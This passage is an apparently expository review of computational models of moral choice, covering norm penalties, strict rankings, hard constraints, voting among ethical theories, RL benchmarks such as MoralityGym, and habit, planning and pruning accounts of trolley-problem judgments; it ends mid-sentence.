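cost = effort + risk × (1 − I)^g

The risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, for example through saliva or private information. I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, and g sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort.

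Suppose that g is 1, biting from the same burrito has a risk of 8 and no effort, and cutting it in two has a risk of 1. Fetching a knife takes an effort of 3 if there is one nearby and 7 if there isn't. The total costs are:

| Relationship | Bite from the same burrito | Fetch a knife from nearby | Fetch a knife from far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues (I = 0.2) | 6.4 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Couple (I = 0.9) | 0.8 | 3.1 | 7.1 |

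An observer who knows these costs can use inverse planning to infer people's relationships and desires from their actions. If two people bite from the same burrito when they could cut it with a nearby knife, they are probably a couple. If the knife is far away, even colleagues might do it, so the observer learns less about their relationship. Colleagues who share a burrito this way must want it more than a couple who do the same, because sharing has a higher cost for colleagues.

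Participants reasoned this way in six experiments, in which 1,554 people read short stories about food, touch, personal space and private information. The model's predictions correlated with average judgments at about 0.99. A model that left out discomfort could not explain why the relationship mattered. Another model, which treated risky actions as direct signs of intimacy, did not capture the effects of desire and effort.

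Part of the model's success may come from the language model that Chen and colleagues used to generate the alternative actions and rate their effort and risk. The model treats each pair as a single planner, so it cannot represent one person's reluctance. It does not specify whether the discomfort comes from disgust, a threat or concern for reputation, so the norm could act either on the reward itself or through the reactions people predict.

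### A car that knows when to break a rule

Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulate a self-driving car facing two conflicting legal norms. The car should not cross a full line between lanes, but it should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass. It plans up to four steps ahead by minimising expected free energy. In an emergency, its preference for reaching the right lane becomes much stronger. The researchers call this mechanism context-dependent preferences.

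The car behaved sensibly in all seven conditions of the simulation. It stayed in its lane when the line was solid and there was no siren. It crossed a dashed line with or without a siren. It also crossed a solid line when there was a siren, and other drivers honked at it.

Despite the legal language, the rule about the full line affects the car's plan only through the reactions the car predicts from other drivers. The car prefers only to reach the right lane and to avoid hearing a honk, which it expects only if it crosses a full line. The emergency rule changes the reward directly. Suppose that reaching the right lane is worth 1 normally and 5 in an emergency, and that a honk subtracts 3. Crossing a full line then scores 1 − 3 = −2 normally and 5 − 3 = 2 in an emergency. If no other driver is around to honk, crossing scores 1 even without an emergency, and the car crosses.

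Constant and colleagues set all the preferences by hand for this one task, and the car does not learn. They suggest a car could learn preferences from local behaviour, such as how often pedestrians cross on red. It would then learn what people do, which may differ from what the law requires.

### Does every norm have a price?

A common objection to treating a norm as a penalty is that a large enough gain will always outweigh it. With a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise, Ruth would break one for a gain of 6, yet many people regard some norms as binding however large the gain.

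People do seem willing to break some norms for enough money. Cost-sensitive participants in the bonus experiments often took the bonus when it was larger. Participants also judged taking a larger bonus less harshly, so the norm itself partly depended on the size of the bonus. Other people may refuse any amount, but an experiment with bonuses of at most 6 francs can't distinguish them from people who would accept a much larger one.

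A designer who wants an artificial agent never to break a norm could make the penalty enormous, but this causes problems when the agent is uncertain. With a penalty of 1,000,000 points, a one-in-100,000 chance of breaking the norm lowers an action's expected score by 10 points, enough to rule out many harmless actions. Removing forbidden actions from the agent's options avoids this trade-off if the agent knows which actions break the norm. But a car that could never cross a solid line would block an ambulance that needed it to move over, and an agent with two conflicting norms might have no permitted action left unless it ranked them strictly.

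The penalty could also grow with the gain. If Ruth's guilt is 1.2 times whatever she earns by breaking a promise, every extra dollar makes breaking it less attractive, and no bribe is large enough to persuade her. This would also fit the finding that people dislike profiting from a stranger's pain. If only her own profit adds to the guilt, she can still break a promise to save someone's life.

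## Combining the terms in one decision

An agent's own needs, its curiosity, other people's welfare and norms can favor different actions. The general objective adds up their scores to resolve the conflict.

Suppose an agent has a meal it values at 4. Its neighbour has a 50% chance of being hungry, and would gain 10 from the meal if hungry and nothing otherwise. The agent gives the neighbour a welfare weight of 0.5. It can eat the meal, give it away, or first ask whether the neighbour is hungry, which reduces the agent's utility by 0.6.

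Eating scores 4, and giving the meal away without asking scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. If the agent asks and learns that the neighbour is hungry, it will give the meal away, since 0.5 × 10 = 5 is more than 4. Otherwise it will eat the meal. Asking therefore scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.6 = 3.9. The agent eats without asking, although it would give the meal to a neighbour it knew to be hungry.

Either curiosity or a norm could make the agent ask. The answer carries one bit of information, so a curiosity bonus of 0.3 per bit raises the score of asking from 3.9 to 4.2, above the 4 for eating. A norm that penalizes eating without asking by 1 lowers the score of eating to 3, below the original 3.9 for asking.

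The norm makes the agent ask but doesn't make it give the meal away. With a welfare weight of 0, asking and then eating scores 3.4, which is more than 3, so the agent asks and then eats whatever the answer. It gives the meal to a hungry neighbour only if its welfare weight is above 0.4. A curious agent with a welfare weight of 0 and no norm would not ask, because asking would score 3.7 and eating would score 4.

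### Weighted sums

Adding the terms works only if they are on the same scale. Suppose a designer starts recording the neighbour's gains in hundredths of a point and forgets to change the weight. The agent will now give up a meal worth 4 points to bring the neighbour a gain of 0.1 points. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, describe the same problem for agents that add up the verdicts of several ethical theories, where a theory that uses smaller units gets too much influence. Theories as different as utilitarianism and rule-based ethics may not have a common unit.

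Even with a common unit, someone has to choose how much each outcome is worth. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a medical drone should lose 10 points for a minute's delay rather than 50. They cite self-driving car research in which collision penalties ranged from 10 to 1,000, and an experiment in which experts needed an average of four attempts to design good rewards for a four-by-four grid.

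Rigley and colleagues take rewards from models that specialists already use, such as a model of predator and prey populations for a drone that might scare wildlife. This makes the numbers less arbitrary within one domain, but the designer still has to combine them. For a drone that delivers disaster aid, they multiply predicted deaths, people affected and financial damage, assuming that all three matter equally. Their agents use model-free reinforcement learning.

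### Strict rankings

If norms are strictly ranked, the agent doesn't need weights to trade one off against another. It compares its options on the most important norm and uses the next norm only to break ties. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh et al., 2026) uses rankings to score agents on 98 variations of the trolley problem. In one, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever so that the trolley kills three others instead, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills only the bystander.

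The benchmark turns a ranking into very unequal weights. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher norm has a weight of

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / 0.01

With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. The table shows the scores, from 0 to 1, when the norms are to avoid harming anyone by pushing them and to minimise deaths.

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
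|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

A strict ranking, like an enormous penalty, goes wrong when the agent is uncertain. Suppose the agent could save all five people by running to another lever, but running has a 1% chance of knocking a bystander in front of the trolley. If avoiding personal harm comes first, running scores at most (0.99 × 200 + 1) / 201 = 0.990. Doing nothing scores 0.995, so under this ranking the agent should let five people die. A strict ranking also cannot represent a dilemma between two equally strong norms, as Rosen and colleagues acknowledge.

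They tested four kinds of trained agent, all of which learn by trial and error without planning. The agents earn 100 points for reaching a goal square and lose 100 if they come to harm, with a small penalty for each step. A separate moral cost records violations of the norms:

- PPO, the model-free method that Yoshida and Man also used, learns from the task reward alone.
- Shaped PPO subtracts 50 times the moral cost from the task reward.
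- PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) try to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping the moral cost within a limit.

The table gives average scores for some of the scenarios, along with those of an agent that acts at random.

| Scenario and top priority | PPO | Shaped PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or lever, avoid personal harm | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.467 |
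| Push or lever, minimise deaths | 0.163 | 0.946 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.249 |
| Complex track with several levers, minimise deaths | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.051 |
| Push, lever or self-sacrifice, avoid personal harm | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.955 |

Shaped PPO, which uses a weighted sum with steep weights, followed the strict rankings best in all 14 combinations of scenario and ranking that Rosen and colleagues report. Ordinary PPO did worse than random in 12 of the 14 and PPO-Lagrangian in 13, even though PPO-Lagrangian's training included the moral cost.

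A high score can mean little, however. The random agent beat CPO in the self-sacrifice scenario, and an agent that lets five people die can score 0.995 if it never pushes anyone.

### Hard constraints

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tested hard constraints, which rule out forbidden actions altogether, on simulated rescue vehicles. These agents do not learn. They plan by breaking a rescue into smaller steps, and can revise the plan along the way.

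Each of the 1,000 scenarios has five victims on a 20-by-20 grid, and the user assigns the agent one of them to rescue. The vehicle can carry two people, and a victim dies if it doesn't arrive within 45 time units. Five randomly placed hazard zones, each four squares by four, are off limits under the norm. Some agents may also pick up other victims nearby if that increases

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

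The table describes the five agents and how often they completed the assigned rescue when crossing a hazard took no extra time.

| Agent | Other victims | Hazard zones | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Ignores them | Enters | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Picks them up if U rises | Enters | 63% |
| Deontic | Ignores them | Avoids | 81% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Picks them up if U rises | Avoids | 51% |
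| Dutiful | Picks one up if U rises and it can still save the assigned victim | Avoids | 81% |

The constraint kept the deontic agent from completing 19% of its assigned rescues, even though breaking it would have taken no extra time. The zones cover about 18% of the grid on average, so most of these failures probably involved victims inside a zone, whom the agent could not reach without breaking the rule. In another version, where entering a hazard square took five extra time units, the constraint helped. The deontic agent completed 81% of its assigned rescues, while the amoral agent, which kept driving through hazards, completed 73%.

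Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making, since the dutiful agent did much better on assigned rescues than the utilitarian-deontic one. But the dutiful agent also rescued more people in total, an average of 1.54 against 1.36. A planner that maximised total rescues under the same constraint would have done at least as well. The utilitarian-deontic agent fell short because it compares its present situation only with the moment after it picks up the extra victim, and ignores the chance that the assigned victim will die later as a result. Keeping commitments therefore partly compensated for short lookahead in this experiment.

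### Voting among ethical theories

A designer who is unsure which ethical theory is right can combine several theories through a vote. Ecoffet and Lehman assign each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, and train a separate learner to pursue each theory's goals. The learners work by trial and error, without planning.

In Nash voting, every theory has the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and its votes are weighted by the agent's credence in it. A learner casts each theory's votes and learns to vote tactically. If there is only one decision, each learner uses its whole budget on the action its theory ranks highest, so the theory with the higher credence always wins. An agent with 51% credence in a rule against causing harm would let a trolley kill a million people rather than divert it towards one. The stakes matter more when another decision follows, because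 a learner may save votes for it.

Nash voting also misses compromises. Suppose ten people are on the main track, and the agent can either push a large man in front of the trolley, killing him, or divert it towards two people. The first two rows of the table follow Ecoffet and Lehman's scoring.

| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
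| Variance voting with equal credences | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

Nash voting leads the agent either to push or to do nothing, depending on which theory has the higher credence. Variance voting, their alternative, finds the compromise. It subtracts each theory's average score, divides by the typical spread of that theory's scores and then adds up the results, weighted by credence. A theory can't gain influence by using bigger numbers. (The last row assumes that this is the only decision the agent ever faces.)

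The weakness of variance voting is that an option no theory favours can change the result. Suppose an agent can only choose whether to divert a trolley from five people towards one. It diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Now suppose it can also press a button that causes a catastrophe, which utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory favours pressing the button, but its presence increases the variance of the utilitarian scores so much that, after normalisation, the difference between one death and five is very small. The agent now diverts the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 89%.

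No voting rule avoids every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if a rule involves no chance, always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options, it must make one voter a dictator. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and an option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. Ecoffet and Lehman warn that voting rules involving chance also have serious problems.

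In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that credences should also depend on the situation. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a patient or a supply of insulin. How many lives the insulin would save depends on how long a military blockade lasts, which the robot has no time to analyse properly. Szabo and Modgil would therefore lower the robot's credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

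This can lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse under every theory. Suppose action A scores 10 and B scores 9 under utilitarianism, while A scores 2 and B scores 1 under deontology. If the credence in utilitarianism is 10% for A and 50% for B, A gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and B gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so the agent picks B. Szabo and Modgil do not consider this a mistake. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A planner could avoid the problem by representing uncertainty about the blockade in its world model and using credences only for uncertainty about ethics.

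### Do people weigh or forbid?

Most trolley problems offer only two extreme options, so they can't be used to test whether people would accept a compromise. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave 1,745 people a dilemma with intermediate options. A country that is certain to win a war can bomb civilians to end it sooner, saving more soldiers than the number of civilians killed. Participants judged 21 versions with different numbers of lives. They judged them twice, with different information each time about who had supported the war or volunteered to fight.

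Seventy-one percent of participants chose at least once to sacrifice some civilians but not as many as possible. Another 367 always gave the same extreme answer, as someone with a strict ranking or a hard constraint would.

The judgments were also consistent. When nobody had taken part in the war willingly, 71% of participants never contradicted the preferences implied by their other answers. Simulated participants who answered at random typically contradicted themselves 61 times.

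A simple weighted sum of lives would not produce these compromises. If each civilian always counts the same and so does each soldier, the best option is at one extreme, except when there is a tie. The formula that fitted the average answers was close to

rightness = √(α × civilians spared) + √((1 − α) × soldiers saved)

The square roots make each additional life within a group count for less, and α is the weight on civilians, which was 0.61 when nobody was willing. Suppose six million soldiers are at risk and each civilian killed saves two of them. Sparing one million civilians and saving four million soldiers then scores 2.03, slightly more than the 1.99 for sparing two million civilians and saving two million soldiers. When the soldiers had volunteered, α rose to 0.80, and sparing two million civilians scored higher.

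Guzmán and colleagues present this as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that an emotional alarm forbids harm absolutely while deliberate reasoning counts lives. Greene replied that his theory allows compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that the theory can't explain why the compromises are so consistent. The results suggest that most people can weigh a prohibition on killing civilians against other lives, at least when judging an imaginary war.

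### Working back from choices to weights

Researchers usually have to infer a person's weights from their choices alone. In the softmax choice rule, β multiplies every value, so doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β. Researchers therefore can't tell from the choices whether someone cares twice as much about everything or chooses less randomly.

Modellers solve this by fixing one weight, such as the weight on a person's own payoff, at 1. The remaining parameters then have different effects. In simulations reported in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, a higher weight on others mainly made altruistic choices more common, while a higher β mainly made them less variable.

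Even with the scale fixed, a person's choices don't fully determine the values behind them, because softmax depends only on the differences between the options' values. Adding 3 to the value of every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) includes an extreme example. If an agent's reward for each action were the logarithm of the probability that a given person chooses it, the agent would behave exactly like that person, but the reward would reveal nothing about the person's motives. When decisions span several steps, an observer also can't detect a bonus for entering a situation if leaving it carries an equal penalty, adjusted for discounting.

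Changing the situation can reveal different motives behind the same choice, as with Ruth's refusal to shock a stranger. In the original version of the meal example, all four agents in this table ask their neighbour.

| Agent | The neighbour says they are hungry | The neighbour is obviously full | Nobody else can eat the meal, and asking costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious (welfare weight 0.5, bonus 0.3 per bit) | Gives | Eats without asking | Asks |
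| Follows the norm (welfare weight 0.5, penalty 1) | Gives | Asks anyway | Asks |
| More caring (welfare weight 0.6) | Gives | Eats without asking | Eats without asking |
| Polite egoist (welfare weight 0, penalty 1) | Eats | Asks anyway | Asks |

van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, used this approach with real people. In an ordinary trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it by 4, and the trustee decides how much to return. A trustee who returns half may want an equal split or may feel guilty about disappointing an investor who expects half.

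To tell these motives apart, the researchers sometimes changed the multiplier to 2 or 6 and told only the trustee. An investor who sends 10 tokens still expects 20 back. If the multiplier is 6, the trustee has 60 tokens, so a trustee who wants equality returns 30 and one who wants to avoid guilt returns 20. If it is 2, the trustee who wants equality returns 10 and the one who wants to avoid guilt still returns 20.

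Of the 57 trustees, 24 mostly split the money equally and 5 mostly met the investor's expectations. Another 21 followed whichever of these rules cost them less, and 7 were greedy. The researchers also simulated choices with known parameters and recovered those parameters almost perfectly. They could not have estimated the same model from the ordinary game, because splitting equally and meeting expectations lead to the same choice there.

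Response times are another source of evidence, since people tend to decide more slowly when two options are close in value. *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* describes a model that uses both choices and response times to estimate how much people care about themselves, others and fairness.

### A model with all four terms

No published model appears to combine all four terms and fit them to people's choices, although a wider search might find one. Researchers have fitted the terms separately or in smaller combinations. Lugrin and colleagues estimated how people weigh their own payoff against other people's, and Zhang and colleagues estimated curiosity in a task that affected nobody else. *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation* compares models in which the moral penalty for cheating either is fixed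 or depends on the payoff. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) covers a wider range of motives, including survival, knowledge, belonging and altruism, but in simulated agents whose priorities the designer can set.

An experiment based on the meal could estimate all four terms. Trials with a neighbour known to be hungry would measure the welfare weight relative to the participant's own need. Trials with a neighbour who is obviously full would measure the norm penalty, and trials in which nobody else can eat the meal would then measure curiosity.

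This only works if people keep the same weights from one kind of trial to the next. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* gives some reason to doubt that they do, because it found that the same person's estimated parameters changed with the set of options offered. However, it studied choices between outcomes at different times, not moral choices.

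## Planning, habit and reflex in moral dilemmas

The models described so far mostly assume that a single process scores every option. People may instead have several processes that score the same options differently. One predicts consequences, another looks up stored values, and reflexes hold people back from options that might turn out badly. Psychologists have used conflicts between these processes to explain why, in the trolley problem, most people accept one way of killing one person to save five but reject another.

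### Three ways to stop a trolley

In each version of the problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. There is one way to save them:

- Side track: you flip a switch that diverts the trolley onto another track, where it kills a man.
- Trapdoor: a large man is standing on a footbridge above the track. You flip a switch that opens a trapdoor beneath him, and his body stops the trolley.
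- Footbridge: you push the man off the footbridge with your hands, and his body stops the trolley.

One man dies and five people live in all three cases, but people judge the cases differently. Most accept diverting the trolley, while about 90% consider the push impermissible, according to a figure cited in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016). *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) reports that people accept the trapdoor much more readily than the push but judge it worse than diverting the trolley.

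The killer touches the victim in the push case but not in the trapdoor case. The trapdoor and side-track cases differ in the role of the man's death. On the side track, his death is a side effect, because the five would survive even if he jumped clear. In the trapdoor case, his body is the means of stopping the trolley. This difference fits the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers have long defended. It holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible when intending the same harm would be wrong.

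### Valuing outcomes and valuing actions

In Greene's theory, an emotional alarm competes with deliberate reasoning, and people judge the push and the switch differently because the push triggers the alarm more strongly. In support of this, people make fewer cost-benefit judgments about such dilemmas while doing another mental task.

In 2013 Cushman argued that emotion and reasoning are the wrong pair to contrast. As Ayars explains, people who favour pushing not only calculate that five is greater than one but also care that the five survive, which takes feeling. The reaction against pushing also takes some information processing, because it has to distinguish a push from the flip of a switch and a means from a side effect.

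Cushman proposed instead that one process, model-based choice, assigns value to outcomes, while the other, model-free choice, assigns value to actions. Model-based choice therefore favours one death over five, however the death comes about. In model-free choice, pushing someone has a low stored value because pushing people has usually led to tears and punishment. Flipping a switch has no such history because it rarely hurts anyone.

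On Cushman's theory, reluctance to push the man is like Ruth's habit of teasing Sam even after his rejection, because the stored value of pushing doesn't reflect the five people this particular push would save.

Cushman explains the difference between means and side effects in the same way. Someone who uses the man to stop the trolley has to adopt "harm this person" as a subgoal, and pursuing that subgoal has usually ended badly. Someone who diverts the trolley needs only the subgoal of diverting it.

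The theory also offers a reason why killing seems worse than letting someone die, which is that a habit learner mainly stores values for actions, not for doing nothing. Cushman and Young (2011) had suggested an explanation that needs no stored value for the action. People tend to see harm as caused and intended more when someone acts than when someone lets it happen, and these judgments then affect the moral verdict.

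### Three processes, three votes

Crockett adds Pavlovian responses, which are fixed tendencies to approach what predicts good outcomes and to withdraw from or freeze at what predicts bad ones. People learn which things predict a bad outcome, but the response doesn't change. If pushing people began to earn thanks, its stored value would gradually rise, but the tendency to freeze at the prospect of screams and blood would remain.

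Crockett compares planning, habit and Pavlovian responses to three experts who each vote on what to do. Each process gives an action a value, and softmax turns the summed values into choice probabilities. The table shows how this could work with invented numbers, where doing nothing scores 0 and β is 1.

| Action | Planning | Habit | Pavlovian | Total | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
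| Push the man | 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 27% |
| Open the trapdoor | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 95% |

Planning supports both actions equally, since each saves a net four lives. Habit discourages only the push. The Pavlovian response discourages both, because both involve a death, but it discourages the push more strongly because physical contact brings the victim's fear and injuries to mind.

This theory has three adjustable numbers for every action and could fit almost any set of judgments, so it needs separate evidence about each process. Crockett cites several findings. People with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which seems to combine habitual and planned values, are less opposed to pushing. Stress, which shifts control from planning to habit, makes people more opposed to sacrificing one person for others. Increasing the activity of serotonin, a brain chemical that researchers link to Pavlovian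 inhibition, has the same effect. Greene's theory could explain most of these findings if the damage weakens emotion and stress weakens reasoning, so they do not show that there are three processes rather than two.

### Pruning a branch that contains a death

The votes in the table can't explain why people judge the trapdoor worse than the side track. In both cases, flipping a switch kills one man, so habit and the Pavlovian response should be the same for both. Crockett attributes the difference to pruning, in which a planner searching a tree of possible futures stops searching a branch, or gives it less weight, when it reaches a bad outcome.

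Let saving five people be worth 5 and the man's death be worth −1, and suppose that any branch containing a death gets half its normal weight. On the side track, the rescue and the death are on separate branches, because the five are safe as soon as the trolley turns. Pruning affects only the death:

5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5

With the trapdoor, the rescue comes about through the death, so both are on the same branch and lose half their weight:

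0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2

Without pruning, both would score 4. If these scores replace the planning votes in the example, the totals are 3.5 for the side track, 1 for the trapdoor and −3 for the push. The chances of acting are then 97%, 73% and 5%, in the same order as people's judgments.

Pruning of this kind makes the trapdoor less attractive but can't make it worse than doing nothing, because half of a net gain is still a gain. The experiment Crockett draws on supports a harsher rule. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) presents a model that counts a loss in full and discounts only what comes after it. Under this rule, the side track would still score 4, while the trapdoor would score −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5. If the planner stopped searching at the man's death, the trapdoor would score −1, and pruning alone would make someone refuse.

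Either rule works only if the planner scores the rescue as a gain. A planner that only counts deaths gives −5 to doing nothing and −1 to flipping either switch. No gain then comes after the man's death for pruning to cut off, so the trapdoor and the side track score the same.

Huys and colleagues tested pruning on 46 people in a task with no moral content. Participants used two buttons to move between six boxes, planning sequences of two to eight moves. Each move brought a gain or a loss. Some moves brought a large loss but could lead to a gain of 140. The large loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. When it was 140, an equally good route always avoided it, so pruning was harmless. When it was 70, pruning could make participants miss a better route. A loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 is worth 70 to someone who looks at both moves, but someone who stops looking after the loss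 60% of the time would value the sequence at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14.

According to the fitted model, 40 of the 46 participants were more likely to stop searching after a large loss than after other moves. This tendency was about equally strong in all three groups, even where it reduced participants' winnings, as one would expect of a reflex. Participants also weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this did not explain why they stopped searching after large losses.

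Applying results from this task to the trolley problem requires a large extrapolation. Participants planned for their own benefit, and they often accepted a large loss when it came early in a short sequence. A trolley dilemma is also short, with only two or three steps. The link with serotonin is uncertain too, and *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* still describes it as a hypothesis.

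No study appears to have directly tested pruning in moral judgment. An experimenter could do so by changing the button task so that a stranger bears the large losses and a group of other people receives the gains, then varying whether the group's gain comes after the stranger's loss or on a separate branch. If Crockett is right, the people who prune most when planning for themselves should also distinguish most sharply between means and side effects.

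### Aversion to pretend harm

If habit gives violent actions low stored values, people should dislike performing them even when they know nobody will get hurt. Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this in *Simulating Murder* (2012) by asking some of their 108 participants to carry out five fake attacks. These participants hit a plastic pipe inside an experimenter's trouser leg with a hammer, smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in the experimenter's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third performed harmless actions that took similar effort, such as hammering an imaginary nail.

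The researchers measured the constriction of participants' blood vessels, a sign of stress. Just before each action, this measure had risen by an average of 75 units in people about to attack, 34 in people about to watch and 29 in people about to do something harmless. Concern for the victim should have affected watchers as much as attackers, so the difference suggests an aversion to the action itself.

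The connection with moral judgment is weaker. Participants whose blood vessels constricted more were less willing to harm one person to save many in written dilemmas (a correlation of −0.32). But the correlation was no stronger among attackers than among watchers. Constriction during a stressful arithmetic task also predicted disapproval in another dilemma about equally well. A general sensitivity to stress could explain both results.

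Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) used a questionnaire to separate the two kinds of aversion. Ayars reports that people who would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several. Being upset by seeing a footballer break a leg did not predict this condemnation.

*Killing for the greater good* (McDonald, Defever and Navarrete, 2017) measured the skin conductance of 222 students in virtual-reality versions of the side-track and footbridge cases. Students were more aroused when saving the five required pushing someone, and those who were more aroused were less likely to do harm. Among those who did push, arousal was higher before the act than after it, as would be expected if arousal serves to hold people back. However, a test of whether arousal explained the effect of the dilemma on students' choices was not statistically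 significant.

Some immoral actions may never reach a vote because people leave them out by default when they consider their options. Ruth, for example, may wash her cup because leaving it dirty doesn't occur to her. In support of this idea, Jonathan Phillips and Cushman reported in 2017 that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral actions impossible than people who had time to reflect. Such a default could explain much everyday good behaviour, but it helps less with trolley problems, because the question presents pushing the man as an option.

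### Objections to the habit theory

Ayars raises three objections to Cushman's theory. One is that people find many actions aversive without considering them wrong. Someone who witnesses an armed robbery in a favourite café may never want to go back, but won't think the other customers are behaving immorally. The participants who fired a fake gun presumably did not think they had done wrong either.

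Aversion alone is therefore not enough to produce condemnation, and Ayars suggests that people must also recognize that the action breaks a rule. They would condemn the push because it violates a rule against intentional harm and also feels terrible. This fits a finding that physical force makes sacrificing someone seem worse only when the harm is intentional. But the combined theory gives up a major attraction of Cushman's proposal, that it could explain these judgments without assuming that people have moral rules in their heads.

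Another objection is that if stored values come from experience, people with different experiences should make different judgments. Yet opposition to the push is widespread, and children as young as three share it. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, and people from poorer backgrounds see more of it than people from richer ones, but a study of 8,778 people found little difference between groups in judgments of such cases. Men were slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person for others, whereas Ayars expects people with more experience of violence to be less willing.

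The theory also implies that an unusual way of pushing someone should seem less bad, because people have less past experience with it. But in one experiment, people were just as opposed to pushing the man with a long pole as with bare hands. Ayars suspects that if the man were already standing on the edge, a gentle nudge would seem as bad as a hard shove, even though gentle nudges rarely hurt anyone. Nobody had tested this when Ayars wrote.

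The remaining objection is about intention. Cushman compares the subgoal "harm a person" with the subgoal "divert a trolley". But someone who diverts the trolley also knowingly harms a person. To explain why that seems less bad, the theory needs one of two further assumptions:

- Stored values attach only to what people intend, and not to side effects they foresee. This would be a strange way to learn. Someone who has learned not to touch fire should also hesitate to reach through the flames for a piece of food. Experiments by Cushman and Morris show that people can form habits of choosing a goal as well as habits of movement, but every goal in those experiments was also a foreseen result, so Ayars argues that they don't settle the matter.
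- Intended harm has had worse consequences than foreseen harm. The victim suffers the same injury either way, however, and people usually get blamed for both. A child who pulls a toy from the bottom of a pile, knowing that the others will fall and break, gets told off even though breaking them was not the aim. Situations in which a good purpose excuses foreseen harm are too rare to teach a child the difference.

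This objection mostly does not apply to Crockett's theory, because pruning depends on where the death occurs in the decision tree, not on what happened when the person harmed others in the past.

### Habits trained by imagination

Habits may come from what people imagine as well as from what they have done or seen, which would weaken the objection about learning histories. In a class of algorithms called Dyna, a world model generates imaginary experiences, and a model-free learner updates its stored values from them as if they were real.

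Suppose a girl has never pushed anyone off anything, so pushing has a stored value of 0. She imagines doing it and predicts an outcome worth −10. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no further rewards after the push, the stored value falls to 0 + 0.2 × (−10 − 0) = −2. After five imagined pushes it is about −6.7, so she has acquired a strong habitual aversion to pushing without hurting anyone.

Learning from imagined outcomes helps to explain why people with different experiences agree. Almost everyone can predict that a fall from a bridge will kill a man, and parents' warnings give sheltered children the same information, so imagination would push everyone's stored values in the same direction. Ayars considers another reply, that the small amount of experience nearly every child has may be enough. The evidence about men is also less damaging than it looks, because if boys' rough play is often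 fun or goes unpunished, more experience of force could give it a better stored value.

But imagination should also be able to undo the habit. If the girl later thinks about the footbridge case, in which pushing has a net value of 4, five imagined rescues would raise the stored value from −6.7 to about 0.5. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, observes that philosophers and psychologists who have thought about these cases for years still feel that pushing is much worse than flipping a switch. Perhaps they learn a separate value for the footbridge, which leaves their general aversion to pushing people unchanged. The aversion could also be Pavlovian, since practice doesn't change that kind of response, or it may come from neither a habit nor a reflex.

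Dyna also makes the habit theory harder to test. If a person's stored values can be copied from a planner's predictions, we can no longer work out what those values should be from the person's past rewards and punishments.

### Intuitions from a rich world model

Railton argues that an immediate moral intuition can come from a detailed model of the situation. Native speakers can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if they cannot state the rule. Similarly, someone who imagines pushing the man may quickly sense how the act would feel, how it would look to others and how hard it would be to defend, yet be unable to explain the resulting judgment.

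He explored this idea by polling the students in his ethics classes about familiar trolley cases and some new ones:

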